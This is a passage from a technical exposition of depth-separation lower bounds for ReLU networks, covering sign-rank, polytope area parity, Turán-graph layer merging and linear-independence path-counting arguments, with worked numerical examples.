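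Averaging many such networks gives a two-layer network that is correct on every input. The 1993 theorem by Hajnal and colleagues then shows that this network must be exponentially wide unless its weights are exponentially large. The averaged network also has a margin, so the sign-rank rounding argument should work as the last step too, at least for activations with bounded slope.

Shrinking the cube to fit the bit strings into the unit ball brings neighbouring strings to within about 1/√d of each other, which would make the function steep. To avoid this, Safran and colleagues attach extra coordinates that keep the points for different strings at least 0.4 apart. They choose these coordinates at random so that a small network gets almost no information about the answer from them. The resulting two-layer lower bound holds for any squared error up to 1/400, and the method could raise this to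 nearly 1/16. For comparison, always answering 1/2 gives a squared error of 1/4. A three-layer ReLU network whose width is linear in d computes the function exactly.

### Divisibility instead of size

Haase and colleagues prove that a ReLU network with integer weights, however wide, needs at least log₂ d hidden layers, rounded up, to compute the maximum of d numbers. That many layers is enough, because each hidden layer can compare numbers in pairs, as in a knockout tournament. The sign-rank argument needs the integer weights to be small, but this proof allows integers of any size and uses their divisibility.

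Some proofs that depth helps translate functions into polytopes. A maximum of linear functions becomes the polytope whose corners are the coefficient vectors of those functions. For example, max(0, x₁, x₂) becomes the triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). Adding two functions corresponds to adding their polytopes point by point, and taking their maximum corresponds to forming the smallest convex set that contains both polytopes. Integer weights produce corners with integer coordinates.

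To see why one hidden layer cannot compute max(0, x₁, x₂), measure areas in units of that triangle. One hidden layer can only produce sums of line segments, which split into parallelograms. A parallelogram with integer corners has even area in these units, while the triangle has area 1. The network may also subtract functions, so we need to rule out the equation

triangle + Q = P,

where P and Q are both sums of segments. Adding Q to the triangle gives area 1, plus the area of Q, plus an even number from the mixed parallelograms. This total is odd, while the area of P is even. Haase and colleagues prove the general version, in which k hidden layers give even volume to every face of dimension 2^k or more.

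A network with integer weights could still compute twice the maximum, since doubling the triangle makes its area 4. Halving the output weights would then give the maximum itself. Such a factor does not affect the sign-rank argument.

*Two ReLU Layers is All You Need* (Brunck, Hertrich and colleagues, October 2026) proves that two hidden layers can exactly compute every function that a ReLU network of any depth computes. One of its two proofs uses constructions that Claude Opus 5.5 proposed, and the model also translated that proof into the proof-checking language Lean. Computing the maximum of six numbers requires three hidden layers if the weights are integers, but *A Hand-Checkable Proof That Two Hidden ReLU Layers Compute the Maximum* (2026) gives a network with fractional weights that computes it with two hidden layers, of 17 and 41 neurons.

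Adding layers beyond three therefore never lets ReLU networks with real weights compute new functions, but it may still reduce the number of neurons needed. The known three-layer constructions can be very wide. For the maximum of d numbers, *Two Hidden Layers Suffice* (2026) uses hidden layers of width O(d²) and 2^O(d log d).

### Lower bounds for three or more layers

The January, June and August results all apply to shallow networks with at least three layers and arbitrary real weights, for which sign-rank alone gives no bound, but each has a different drawback.

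Safran's result concerns a natural function, but the gap is only polynomial. If L is between 3 and log₂ log₂ d, a network with L layers that computes the maximum of d numbers exactly must have width at least

0.1 · d^(1 + 1/(2^(L−2) − 1)).

For d = 65,536, this is about 429 million neurons with three layers and 264,000 with four. The tournament uses 17 layers and a width of 98,304.

The maximum has a crease for each pair of coordinates, where those two tie for the largest value. In the proof, Safran draws a graph with a vertex for each coordinate and joins two vertices if no neuron in the first layer accounts for their crease. If the layer is narrow, the graph has so many edges that, by Turán's theorem, it contains a large group of coordinates all joined to one another. Setting the other coordinates to very negative values then fixes which first-layer neurons are active. The first layer becomes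 linear and merges with the second, leaving a network with one layer fewer that computes the maximum of the group. Repeating this eventually gives a two-layer network for the maximum of three numbers, which is impossible.

*Every Layer Counts* obtains an exponential gap by merging layers in a similar way. It starts with a ridge, max(0, 1 − |u₁|), that no linear function approximates well. An extra hidden layer makes 2^d tiny copies of this function near the corners of a cube, shifted slightly so that no hyperplane meets more than d of them. Each first-layer neuron bends along only one hyperplane, so a first layer of width w bends on at most wd copies. On each of the other copies, the first layer is linear and merges with the next layer.

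Repeating the construction gives, for every L ≥ 2, a function that L + 1 layers of width O(d⁴) compute exactly. With L layers and width up to

2^d/(2d(L − 1)),

the squared error is at least 1/24. For d = 50 and L = 3, this width is about 5.6 trillion.

The copies have to be exponentially small. Enlarging them until the function has slope at most 1 moves all the inputs exponentially far from the origin. The theorem therefore avoids Vardi and Shamir's barrier, which applies only if most inputs lie within a polynomial distance. Rescaling cannot remove the exponential factor, because bringing the inputs closer makes the function proportionally steeper.

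The second theorem in *Every Layer Counts* avoids this exponential factor by requiring exact computation. It uses a slight distortion of the pyramid max(0, 1 − |x₁| − … − |x_d|), with inputs between −1 and 1 and slope at most 2√d. The function has 2^(d−1) points near which no two-layer network can match it, so a three-layer network needs a first-layer bend through each of them. Each first-layer neuron bends along one hyperplane, which contains at most d of these points, so the first layer must have at least 2^(d−1)/d neurons. Four layers need only polynomial width. Three layers can also compute the function, by Brunck and colleagues' theorem, but only at exponential width. The bound does not rule out a narrow three-layer network that closely approximates the function.

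*Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* is the only one of the three that uses bits as inputs. Its function assigns a different prime to each of m bits and multiplies the square roots of the primes whose bits are 1. For two bits with primes 2 and 3, the possible outputs are 1, √2, √3 and √6. A ReLU network can compute this function in m + 1 layers of constant width by processing one bit per layer. At each step, one neuron multiplies the product so far by the new factor, another keeps the product unchanged, and the bit sets one of them to zero.

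To prove the lower bound, the paper follows every path from an input to the output and multiplies the weights along it. For a given input, the network's output is the sum of these products over the paths that are active. A network with L layers of width w has O(w^L) paths, so all its outputs are sums of numbers from one list of that length. The 2^m required outputs are linearly independent over the rational numbers, meaning that no combination of them with rational coefficients is 0 unless all the coefficients are. The list must therefore have at least 2^m entries, which gives

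w^L = Ω(2^m).

For m = 100, the width must be of order 34 million with four layers and 1,000 with ten. Unlike Mukherjee and Basu's product of layer widths, this count works for weights of any size, but only if the output is infinitely precise.

### When only the sign has to be right

Most of the other lower bounds do not apply to classifiers. For example, a network for inner product mod 2 might output 1/2 + 10^(−100) when the answer is 1 and 1/2 − 10^(−100) when it is 0. Its squared error is almost exactly 1/4, about the same as always guessing 1/2, so Safran and colleagues' theorem does not rule it out. The sign-rank bound rules out such a network if it is small and its hidden weights are small integers, whatever its output weights are.

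Exact computation can be hard even when the sign is easy to compute. One threshold gate can decide whether the product of square roots of primes is at least c, because taking logarithms turns the product into a weighted sum. Similarly, a two-layer network with d hidden neurons can decide whether the largest of d numbers is positive, because this happens exactly when max(0, x₁) + … + max(0, x_d) is positive.

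Telgarsky's crossing argument bounds the number of sign errors without any limit on the weights, but it requires activations made of a few polynomial pieces, such as the ReLU. A single cosine neuron can match whether the triangle wave is above or below 1/2 at every point, however many peaks the wave has. The sign-rank bound for inner product mod 2 also covers cosine neurons.
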